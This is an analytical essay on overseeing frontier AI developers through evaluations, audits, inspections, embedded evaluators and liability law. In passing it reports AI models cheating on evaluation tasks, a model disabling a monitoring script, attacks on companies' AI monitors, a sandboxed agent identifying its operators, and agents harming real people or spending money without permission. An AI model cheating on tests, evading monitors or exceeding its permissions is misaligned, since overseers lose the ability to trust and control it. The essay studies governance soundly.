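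A single scoring decision can greatly change the result of an evaluation. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model tries a long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator leaves out the cheated attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and well within it under the last. If success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, the choice of rule can greatly change the task length at which they cross 50 per cent.

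None of these scoring rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it hasn't shown. But if the worry is that a model will get around human controls, finding a way to cheat may itself be the dangerous skill. A law that required extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 40 hours, for example, would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under some scoring rules and exempt it under others.

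### Running out of hard tests

A test can't distinguish between strong models once they all pass it. By May 2026 a single model had completed both of AISI's ranges, and The Decoder described the institute's test environment as saturated. AISI had anticipated this and spent part of the year building harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Experts took five months to design, build and secure it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

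AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the new range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The model starts with a network connection but no password, and must gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. "We expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer," said Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, as quoted by Fakti.bg.

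Some features of the range made it easier than its designers intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. One of Windows' main security features was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. Individual machines had automated protection, but no team of people or AI systems was responding to the attack. Even so, the two Astra models ran experiments and built their own tools to find ways in, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

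The two models still differ in speed on Zero Energy, where the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. But because both models succeeded every time, nobody knows how much harder a network they could break into. The institute published these results less than three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is less time than it took to build the range.

One of the simplest arguments for releasing a model is that it failed a hard test and so cannot do serious damage. This argument weakens as models exhaust the available tests. Once a model passes, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold. Evaluators can test the safeguards too, but attackers keep inventing ways around them, so a result from September may be out of date by December.

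### Culture, concealment and rushed testing

Evaluators learn little about the people who built a model by testing it. An outside evaluator might catch a model switching off a monitoring script, as in the earlier example, but would not learn that an engineer had already noticed and played it down. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company from a test of one component, since risk also depends on the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions. AISI has gone somewhat beyond testing models by attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their AI systems. These attacks can show whether a monitor raises an alert, but not whether anyone at the company acts on it.

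Evaluations sometimes suggest that a company has concealed a danger. If a company's safety report omits attacks on hospital networks and an outside test shows that the model is good at them, the public learns about the danger, which may be what matters most. But the outside test doesn't show whether the company deleted its own result or ran a weaker test and found nothing. To find out, an investigator needs a witness or internal records, which an auditor may be able to see.

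An outside evaluator with enough time can find dangers that a hurried team missed, but the test result does not show why the company missed them. Suppose a company reports that its model has no dangerous chemistry skills, and an outside laboratory finds such skills two months later. The laboratory could get the same result if the company cut its tests short, if the company's testers had enough time but used poor prompts or an earlier checkpoint, or if the laboratory used better tools that did not exist before the release.

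An evaluation won't reveal that a company rushed if the model is harmless. Another evaluation of GPT-4o, for example, might have found nothing wrong, and the company would have looked careful when it had only been lucky. Evaluations will therefore miss many cases of haste, including some that a regulator could have taken as a warning about the company's next launch.

A model's score doesn't show whether its testing was rushed, but outside evaluators know how long they had with the model. The EU code recommends twenty business days, so an evaluator who got nine calendar days, or at most seven business days, can report that its access fell far short, if its contract allows. Such a report is good evidence that the outside test was rushed, and it makes it more likely that the internal one was too.

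### What evaluations cost

Skilled staff are probably the largest expense. Help Net Security gives a median cost per run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $6,700. Five months' pay for just one of the experts who built the range would be several times that. But compute costs rise quickly when evaluators need thousands of runs to find rare behaviour. At $168 each, 3,000 runs would cost about half a million dollars.

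Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluation results can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Evaluators therefore have to repeat much of the work.

Giving evaluators secure access is another burden. They often need a version of the model without safeguards, which is also the version criminals would most like to steal, and each additional evaluator is another place it could be stolen from. The agents under test can also be a security problem. When AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite the precautions. A poorly contained test can itself cause harm, as happened in 2026 when agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations acted against real people and organisations.

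Twenty business days is a long time for a developer whose rival is about to launch, but the delay has some value for everyone else. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cites an AISI finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trail the most advanced models by four to six months. He expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027. Organisations that learn of those skills from a test have a few months to patch their systems and take old machines off the internet.

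## Audits and inspections: checking what a company does

Auditors and inspectors examine a company's records and systems and question its staff. They look for facts that testing a model won't reveal, for example that the developer cut its testing from six weeks to nine days, or that forty people share the password to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

Audits and inspections differ in who pays, who sets the standard, who chooses the timing and what happens if the company refuses. A company normally pays its own auditor and agrees the dates and scope with it. The standard may come from a law or an industry body, but for frontier AI it is often the developer's own framework, which the developer can rewrite. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as is established practice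 in finance.

A public authority pays its inspectors, though it may recover the money from the industry in fees. It applies rules that legislators or officials wrote and can choose when to inspect, and a company that turns its inspectors away risks a fine or a closure order. Audits become more like inspections if a law makes them compulsory, as some American bills would, because the company can no longer decide whether to have one, though it may still choose the auditor.

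### From a claim to a published opinion

An audit starts with a claim or standard precise enough to check. Suppose a developer's framework promises 200 tests for dangerous capabilities on the final version of every model. An auditor can check whether the developer ran them, but would need outside criteria to check a promise to test "thoroughly". Brundage and colleagues say that no detailed, generally accepted criteria for frontier AI exist yet. They want auditors to check a developer's claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice, so that a company could not pass simply by promising little. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

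The auditor then gathers evidence. The weakest kind is a written assurance from the company that it ran the 200 tests. Logs produced automatically by the testing software are better, because someone would have to fake them to mislead the auditor. Records that staff made for their own use, such as notes of who approved an exception, are also better. Interviews help the auditor learn whether people follow the written procedure. For example, if the head of safety is supposed to sign the release checklist, an engineer may mention that someone else usually signs it.

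An auditor can't read everything, so they take a sample. If staff skipped or botched 10 of the 200 tests, an auditor who picks 20 at random has about a 66 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. A sample of about 50 raises the chance to 95 per cent. If only one test was bad, a sample of 20 would include it 10 per cent of the time. These figures assume the auditor picks from a complete list. If the company picks the 20, it can leave out all the bad tests.

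Next, the auditor judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The company usually sees a draft so that it can correct factual errors. It can also use this chance to argue for softer wording, so Brundage and colleagues propose recording the company's objections and sending unresolved disputes to something like arbitration.

Finally, the auditor would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Brundage and colleagues want the report to list what the audit left out and why. A note that the company refused access to its unreleased models may be more informative than the conclusion. They also want each opinion to list the conditions it depends on, such as a model version and a set of safeguards, and to lapse when those change.

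### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far to trust an audit. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Can find | Would probably miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
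| 2, moderate | Months; deeper access to systems, samples of logs, decision records, interviews | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
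| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced visits | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest jump is from the second level to the third, because at the first two the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that the third level might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. All audits that a developer can buy in 2026 therefore rely partly on trusting the developer to be honest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models to be among the first audits to reach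 level one.

An audit can also mislead even when all its findings are correct. The auditor may examine a public model while staff use a riskier internal one, or the company may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. The public service may be secure while the servers that hold the model's weights are not. Brundage and colleagues call these abstraction errors, and cite them as the reason for auditing whole companies instead of single models.

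### Auditors on the staff

A developer can also have internal auditors, who check its controls and report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they check. They are standard in listed companies and banks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares what such a team could examine. Checking a model's behaviour gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs rare specialists, can delay a release, and soon goes out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Checking the systems around the model, such as access controls and incident response, costs less, and the results stay valid for longer. Checking governance, for example whether a safety committee can stop a release in practice, costs least, and the results stay valid longest.

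The EU's code of practice asks developers to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance and to report the results to the board. But Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets developers choose who does the work.

Internal auditors can see nearly everything without exposing the company's secrets to outsiders. But the company pays their salaries and the public normally sees none of their reports, so Brundage and colleagues do not consider them independent enough to reassure outsiders. They are most useful to a board that wants to know the truth. If testers have complained about a nine-day test and their managers have not passed this on, an internal auditor may be the only person who can both find out and report directly to the directors. If the directors are also in a hurry, the report will probably go no further.

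### When the client picks the auditor

An auditor that reports bad news may lose the client. It can avoid this without lying, by taking a smaller sample, accepting a vague answer, or describing a failure as an area for improvement. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. An audit firm that specialised in frontier AI would also have only a few clients.

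When companies choose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency may bring an auditor more business than a reputation for honesty. Auditors can argue that their business depends on being seen as honest, which would be convincing if the people who rely on the reports chose the auditors.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the argument in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire a certified auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The system had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid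 an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

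Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit, and the new system cut that to about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms.

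Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Water pollution fell clearly, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes hardest, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

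The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and the re-checks. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change. Honest reports also had consequences in Gujarat, where the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten in the year before the study.

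The results support the worry about client-paid auditors, but the remedy would be harder to apply to frontier AI. Gujarat had around 40 audit firms and hundreds of plants, so random assignment was easy. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and perhaps as many competent auditors, so a large share of the possible pairs would have a conflict of interest. The colleges could also check an auditor's pollution reading by repeating it ten days later. A second AI auditor could rerun a test or recount the hours in a log, but might reasonably disagree with the first about whether managers listen to warnings.

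Central payment would transfer most easily to AI, since developers could pay into a fund that a public body runs. Brundage and colleagues would require that, at the third level, someone other than the developer pay, and they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

### Powers in Europe and evidence from California

The EU's AI Act probably contains the strongest inspection powers over frontier developers so far. The European Commission can demand a general-purpose model's technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give access through an interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. A scientific panel can prompt an investigation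 by alerting the Commission. The Commission can order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market.

A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, so there is hardly any record of their use. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

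These powers have some limits as written. The provisions on models cover documents and technical access, but give no express right to enter an office unannounced or to question engineers. A request for information must also state its purpose, which tells the company what the Commission is looking for.

Researchers have better evidence on inspections from older industries, though the effect of inspections is hard to measure. Inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble, so the workplaces they visit may have more injuries than others even if the visits help. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) points out that comparisons without random selection can be highly inaccurate. California's workplace-safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random, which avoids the problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine,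 Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces the agency had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked.

In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries than the others and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced sales, employment or wages, or drove firms out of business. This is good evidence that an occasional visit from an inspector with legal powers can change a company's behaviour at little cost to it.

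In a second experiment in Gujarat, the regulator doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. One likely reason is that the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves. An AI inspectorate would therefore probably want some random visits, so that no developer feels safe from inspection, and others that follow up suspicions. But it would struggle to measure its effect. Workplace injuries are common enough for a study of 818 workplaces to detect a 9 per cent change, but catastrophes caused by AI are too rare, and frontier developers too few, for a similar study.

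### Inspectors and evaluators who stay

Some inspectors work at the site they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, posts resident inspectors at the plants, usually at least two to a site. They watch daily work, follow how the operator deals with faults, and are on hand when something goes wrong. A long-standing federal rule gives them the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbids the plant's staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The NRC pays the inspectors and recovers most of its budget through fees charged to the industry. It moves them after some years so they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

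Resident inspectors can still miss a serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside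 evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. METR can publicly object to a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. Another evaluator, Faculty, is an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant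 business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. The criticism seems fair, since OpenAI offers access only to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use.

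| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Equal to that of regular employees | Close to that of the risk-assessment teams, with some exclusions | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Publication | The regulator decides | No company veto on findings about risks, incidents and practices; narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information |
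| If they find a danger | The regulator can fine the operator or order a shutdown | They can warn the company and, within the agreed limits, the public | They can warn the company and, within the agreed limits, the public |

Embedded evaluators may come to know as much about a developer as a resident inspector knows about a reactor, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to act on what they find. A developer that dislikes the findings could also decline to renew the arrangement, whereas a reactor operator cannot remove the NRC's inspectors.

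### Fees, experts and secrets

The fees are small for frontier developers. A level-one audit would cost about as much as one Anthropic engineer earns in a year, based on the earlier median pay estimate of $557,000. The highest levels would cost several million dollars a year, which is still a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue.

Qualified people are harder to find. An audit team needs expertise in AI evaluation, security and corporate governance, and many people with that expertise own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects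 a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Six people certainly can't cover a whole company, but a team that picks its questions well may do better than he expects.

Auditors who see a developer's secrets could leak them. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR's embedded team works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Auditors can reduce the risk of leaks by working on the company's premises and on monitored devices, but the monitoring may show the company what the auditors are looking for. Brundage and colleagues therefore want testing environments that hide the auditors' tests from the developer.

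Audits can also turn into box-ticking. Gujarat's regulator distrusted the audit reports so much that its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality, yet plants still had to buy one every year. A checklist for AI audits would also go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a developer audited once a year might release three new models between audits.

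### What the records contain and what they leave out

Audits and inspections work best against rushed testing, because it leaves dated records. If a framework promises six weeks of tests and the logs cover nine days, an auditor can prove the breach without knowing any chemistry or hacking, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Audits work less well if the framework never said how long the tests would take. An annual audit might also come months after the release, so someone would have to check the logs beforehand to prevent a rushed launch.

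Concealment is much harder to catch, because any check that relies on records the company selects will miss it. A vice-president who deletes the hospital-network result from the safety report will not hand the original to the auditor. Some companies even falsify records, as the Japanese utility TEPCO did with inspection records at its nuclear plants.

Auditors can respond by looking for evidence that is harder to edit. If a developer's chips could have done 100 units of work in March and the projects it declares account for only 85, it has to explain the other 15. Some chips may have been idle or broken, or the company may have trained a model it did not mention. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting, but say it is technically difficult and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take the company's figures on trust. An inspector who knows which original files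 she needs, and has the power to demand them, is in a stronger position.

Documents are a poor guide to a company's culture, because a company can have a policy that invites staff to raise concerns and still sideline those who do. Interviews help if people speak freely. A long stay helps more, because an evaluator who works beside engineers for months will hear about warnings that led to no action.

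But the terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI make this kind of evidence hard to publish. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can at least say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But if an engineer says her team has stopped reporting problems because nothing gets done about them, there may be no record to support her claim, and the company has little reason to confirm it.

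Employees may also be wary of talking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators who arrived at OpenAI in November probably heard less from employees than they would have in September.

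Auditors and inspectors won't find a capability that nobody has looked for unless they test the model themselves. But they can judge how likely it is that a developer has missed one. An auditor who reads the test plans might notice that the developer has never checked whether its models can help with chemistry when connected to other software, or that its testers stop at the first reassuring result.

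## Liability: paying for harm and opening company records

Liability can make AI development safer in two ways. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a financial reason to look for problems before release, even if nobody ever sues. If someone does sue, a court can order the company to hand over internal documents and make its staff answer questions under oath, which can expose misconduct even when the claimant loses.

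According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the threat of damages may be one of the strongest incentives to prevent harm. Congress is moving slowly on AI, so for now most injured people have to sue under existing laws. The threat's effectiveness depends heavily on how large the harm is and whether anyone can trace it.

### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984), the economist Shavell gives four factors that help decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

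Liability lets companies choose their own precautions and makes them pay for their mistakes. This makes sense when companies understand a risk better than officials, who might demand the wrong precautions. A frontier developer usually knows far more about its model than any official does, but how much it knows depends on how thoroughly it tests it. If courts held developers liable only for dangers they knew about, a developer could reduce its legal risk by testing less.

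Developers' limited ability to pay for very large harms is a reason to favour regulation over liability. A frontier developer could compensate someone whose bank account its AI agent emptied, but not the victims of an epidemic its AI helped cause. The company's market value is a poor guide to what victims would receive, since its shares would probably collapse on news of the disaster.

Developers can also escape lawsuits in several ways. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public registry of code, to stop accepting new users. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers only later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating. Until the researchers made that link, RubyGems could not have known whom to sue. Even when victims know which model harmed them, it can be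 hard to divide the blame among the developer, its data suppliers, the business that deployed the model and the user, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out.

Contracts can also shift responsibility to customers. Dickinson Wright describes an AI provider whose commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause may stop a customer from recovering money from the provider, but it does not bind a third party whose network an AI agent breaks into.

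Liability seems cheap to run if harm is rare, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while an inspectorate costs money every year. But each case can be very expensive. Shavell counts lawyers' fees, the litigants' time and the cost of operating the courts. Claimants can share some of these costs. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that when eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, they filed separately but used the same counsel, and their complaints share long passages.

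For a frontier developer, knowledge and running costs mostly favour liability, while its limited assets and the difficulty of tracing harm favour regulation. For catastrophes, the limit on assets probably matters most. Shavell thinks the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. But *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) concludes that using both is generally best, because regulators know too little about the risk and injurers don't expect to pay for all the harm they cause.

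### A precaution that the developer won't buy

Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. If the harm occurs, the victims have a 50 per cent chance of proving that the model caused it. These figures are invented to illustrate how the incentive can fail.

The expected harm is 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion. The developer can't pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $0.5 billion. If a precaution costing $2 billion would remove the risk, society would be $3 billion better off on average, but the developer would spend $2 billion to save $0.5 billion.

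| Assets | Chance of proving causation | Expected liability | Is the $2 billion precaution worth it to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50% | $0.5 billion | No |
| $100 billion | 100% | $1 billion | No |
| $400 billion | 50% | $2 billion | It breaks even |
| $500 billion | 50% | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| $500 billion | 100% | $5 billion | Yes |

Better courts alone would not fix this. Even if victims could always prove causation, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything would cost a $100 billion company only $1 billion on average. The executives might still buy the precaution because they care about their reputations or the people they could hurt, but the threat of damages wouldn't persuade them to.

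The threat of liability works much better for smaller harms. If a flaw in a chatbot has a 20 per cent chance of causing $50 million of harm, and victims can prove their case half the time, the expected liability is $5 million. The company could easily pay the full damages, so it has a financial reason to spend $2 million on a fix.

### Three repairs and their problems

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation, to charge developers for risks too large to compensate. If a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would also pay for the risk of the catastrophe. An incident in ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) is a modest example. OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without permission, and the same safeguard failure might have allowed much larger losses.

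In the earlier example, the developer expects to pay for only $0.5 billion of the $5 billion in expected harm. Suppose the same flaw also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a minor incident, and its victims would win in court half the time. The developer then has a 10 per cent chance of losing a minor case. Punitive damages of $45 billion in that case would add the missing $4.5 billion to its expected liability. The developer could just about pay such an award, and the $2 billion precaution would be well worth buying.

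But $45 billion is a very large award for a minor incident. The court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and expert witnesses' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive awards of more than about nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A developer facing such an award would also have a very strong reason to hide the minor incident.

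Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims. If the developer had to insure against the full $500 billion, the insurer would expect to pay out 0.01 × 0.5 × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, and would have to charge at least that much. An insurer that could verify that the developer had taken the precaution might waive nearly all of the premium, so taking the precaution would save the developer money.

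No insurer could pay $500 billion. With a more realistic $100 billion of cover on top of the developer's own assets, victims could recover at most $200 billion. The expected payout would then be only $1 billion, which is too little to justify the precaution. Insurers also have almost no record of AI catastrophes on which to base their premiums. If they charge careful and careless developers the same premium, insurance could weaken the incentive to be careful.

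Strict liability would make developers pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Suppose that, under ordinary negligence rules, victims who can prove causation have only a 60 per cent chance of also proving carelessness. Expected liability in the original example then falls from $0.5 billion to $0.3 billion, and strict liability restores it to $0.5 billion. Strict liability helps victims who can't reconstruct what the developer should have done, but the developer's assets still limit what it can pay, and causation is still difficult to prove.

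Critics of strict liability worry that developers would withhold useful models, because they would pay for all the accidents but receive only part of the benefit. Strict liability may also reveal less about the company. Victims who don't have to prove carelessness have less reason to demand the emails that would show it, and judges have less reason to order the company to hand them over.

### How a lawsuit opens the files

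In American lawsuits, the two sides exchange evidence before trial in a process called discovery. If the company fails to get the case dismissed early, each side can usually demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. A judge can punish a company that withholds or destroys evidence. Unlike an auditor, whom the company pays, the opposing lawyers gain from finding something wrong.

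Litigation over ignition switches at General Motors (GM) shows how much this process can reveal. In March 2010, Brooke Melton died in Georgia when her Chevrolet Cobalt crashed. The ignition switch in these cars could slip out of position during driving, which shut off the engine and could disable the airbags. GM engineers had known since at least 2004 that the switch could slip, but the company treated this as an inconvenience to customers. The federal road-safety regulator had considered airbag failures in these cars and decided against a formal investigation.

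An engineer working for Melton's parents compared the switch from her car with a newer one and found that the newer switch was harder to turn, although both had the same part number. In April 2013 the family's lawyer questioned Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, who denied under oath that he had approved any change. A document that emerged later showed that he had approved the change in 2006. GM began recalling cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million over the switch. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

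GM's own investigators had struggled for years to understand why older cars failed more often than newer ones. The Meltons' engineer found the answer by examining the part, much as an outside evaluator might examine a model. Questioning DeGiorgio under oath then showed that someone at GM needed to explain what had happened. But nearly four years passed between Melton's death and the recall. A frontier developer with a major release about every 110 days would launch about 13 models in that time.

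Discovery has exposed a frontier developer's private records, though not in a case about safety. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company over its change from a nonprofit into a business. Court filings included a 2017 diary entry in which Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote that "maybe we should just flip to a for profit". The judge cited the diary in January 2026 when she indicated that the case would go to trial, according to The Independent's *Judge indicates Elon Musk's fraud lawsuit against OpenAI will head to trial*. A safety auditor would be very unlikely to see an executive's diary.

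### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT, running on the model GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months. They also allege that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google and compressed months of planned safety tests into a week, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death and says that he broke its terms of use.

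The allegation about the week of testing closely follows what insiders had told the press in 2024, so it doesn't independently confirm those reports. Discovery could confirm them if it produced the original test schedule or messages in which staff asked for more time. The insiders' disclosures would then have helped the family work out what to ask for.

Even with those documents, the Raines would have to connect the shortened tests to Adam's death. The press reports mostly concerned tests for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Several more weeks of those tests might have revealed nothing about how the model would talk to a distressed teenager over many months. The Raines' lawyers could argue that a less hurried company would also have tested long conversations, but they would need evidence that OpenAI had planned such tests or that a careful developer would have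 run them.

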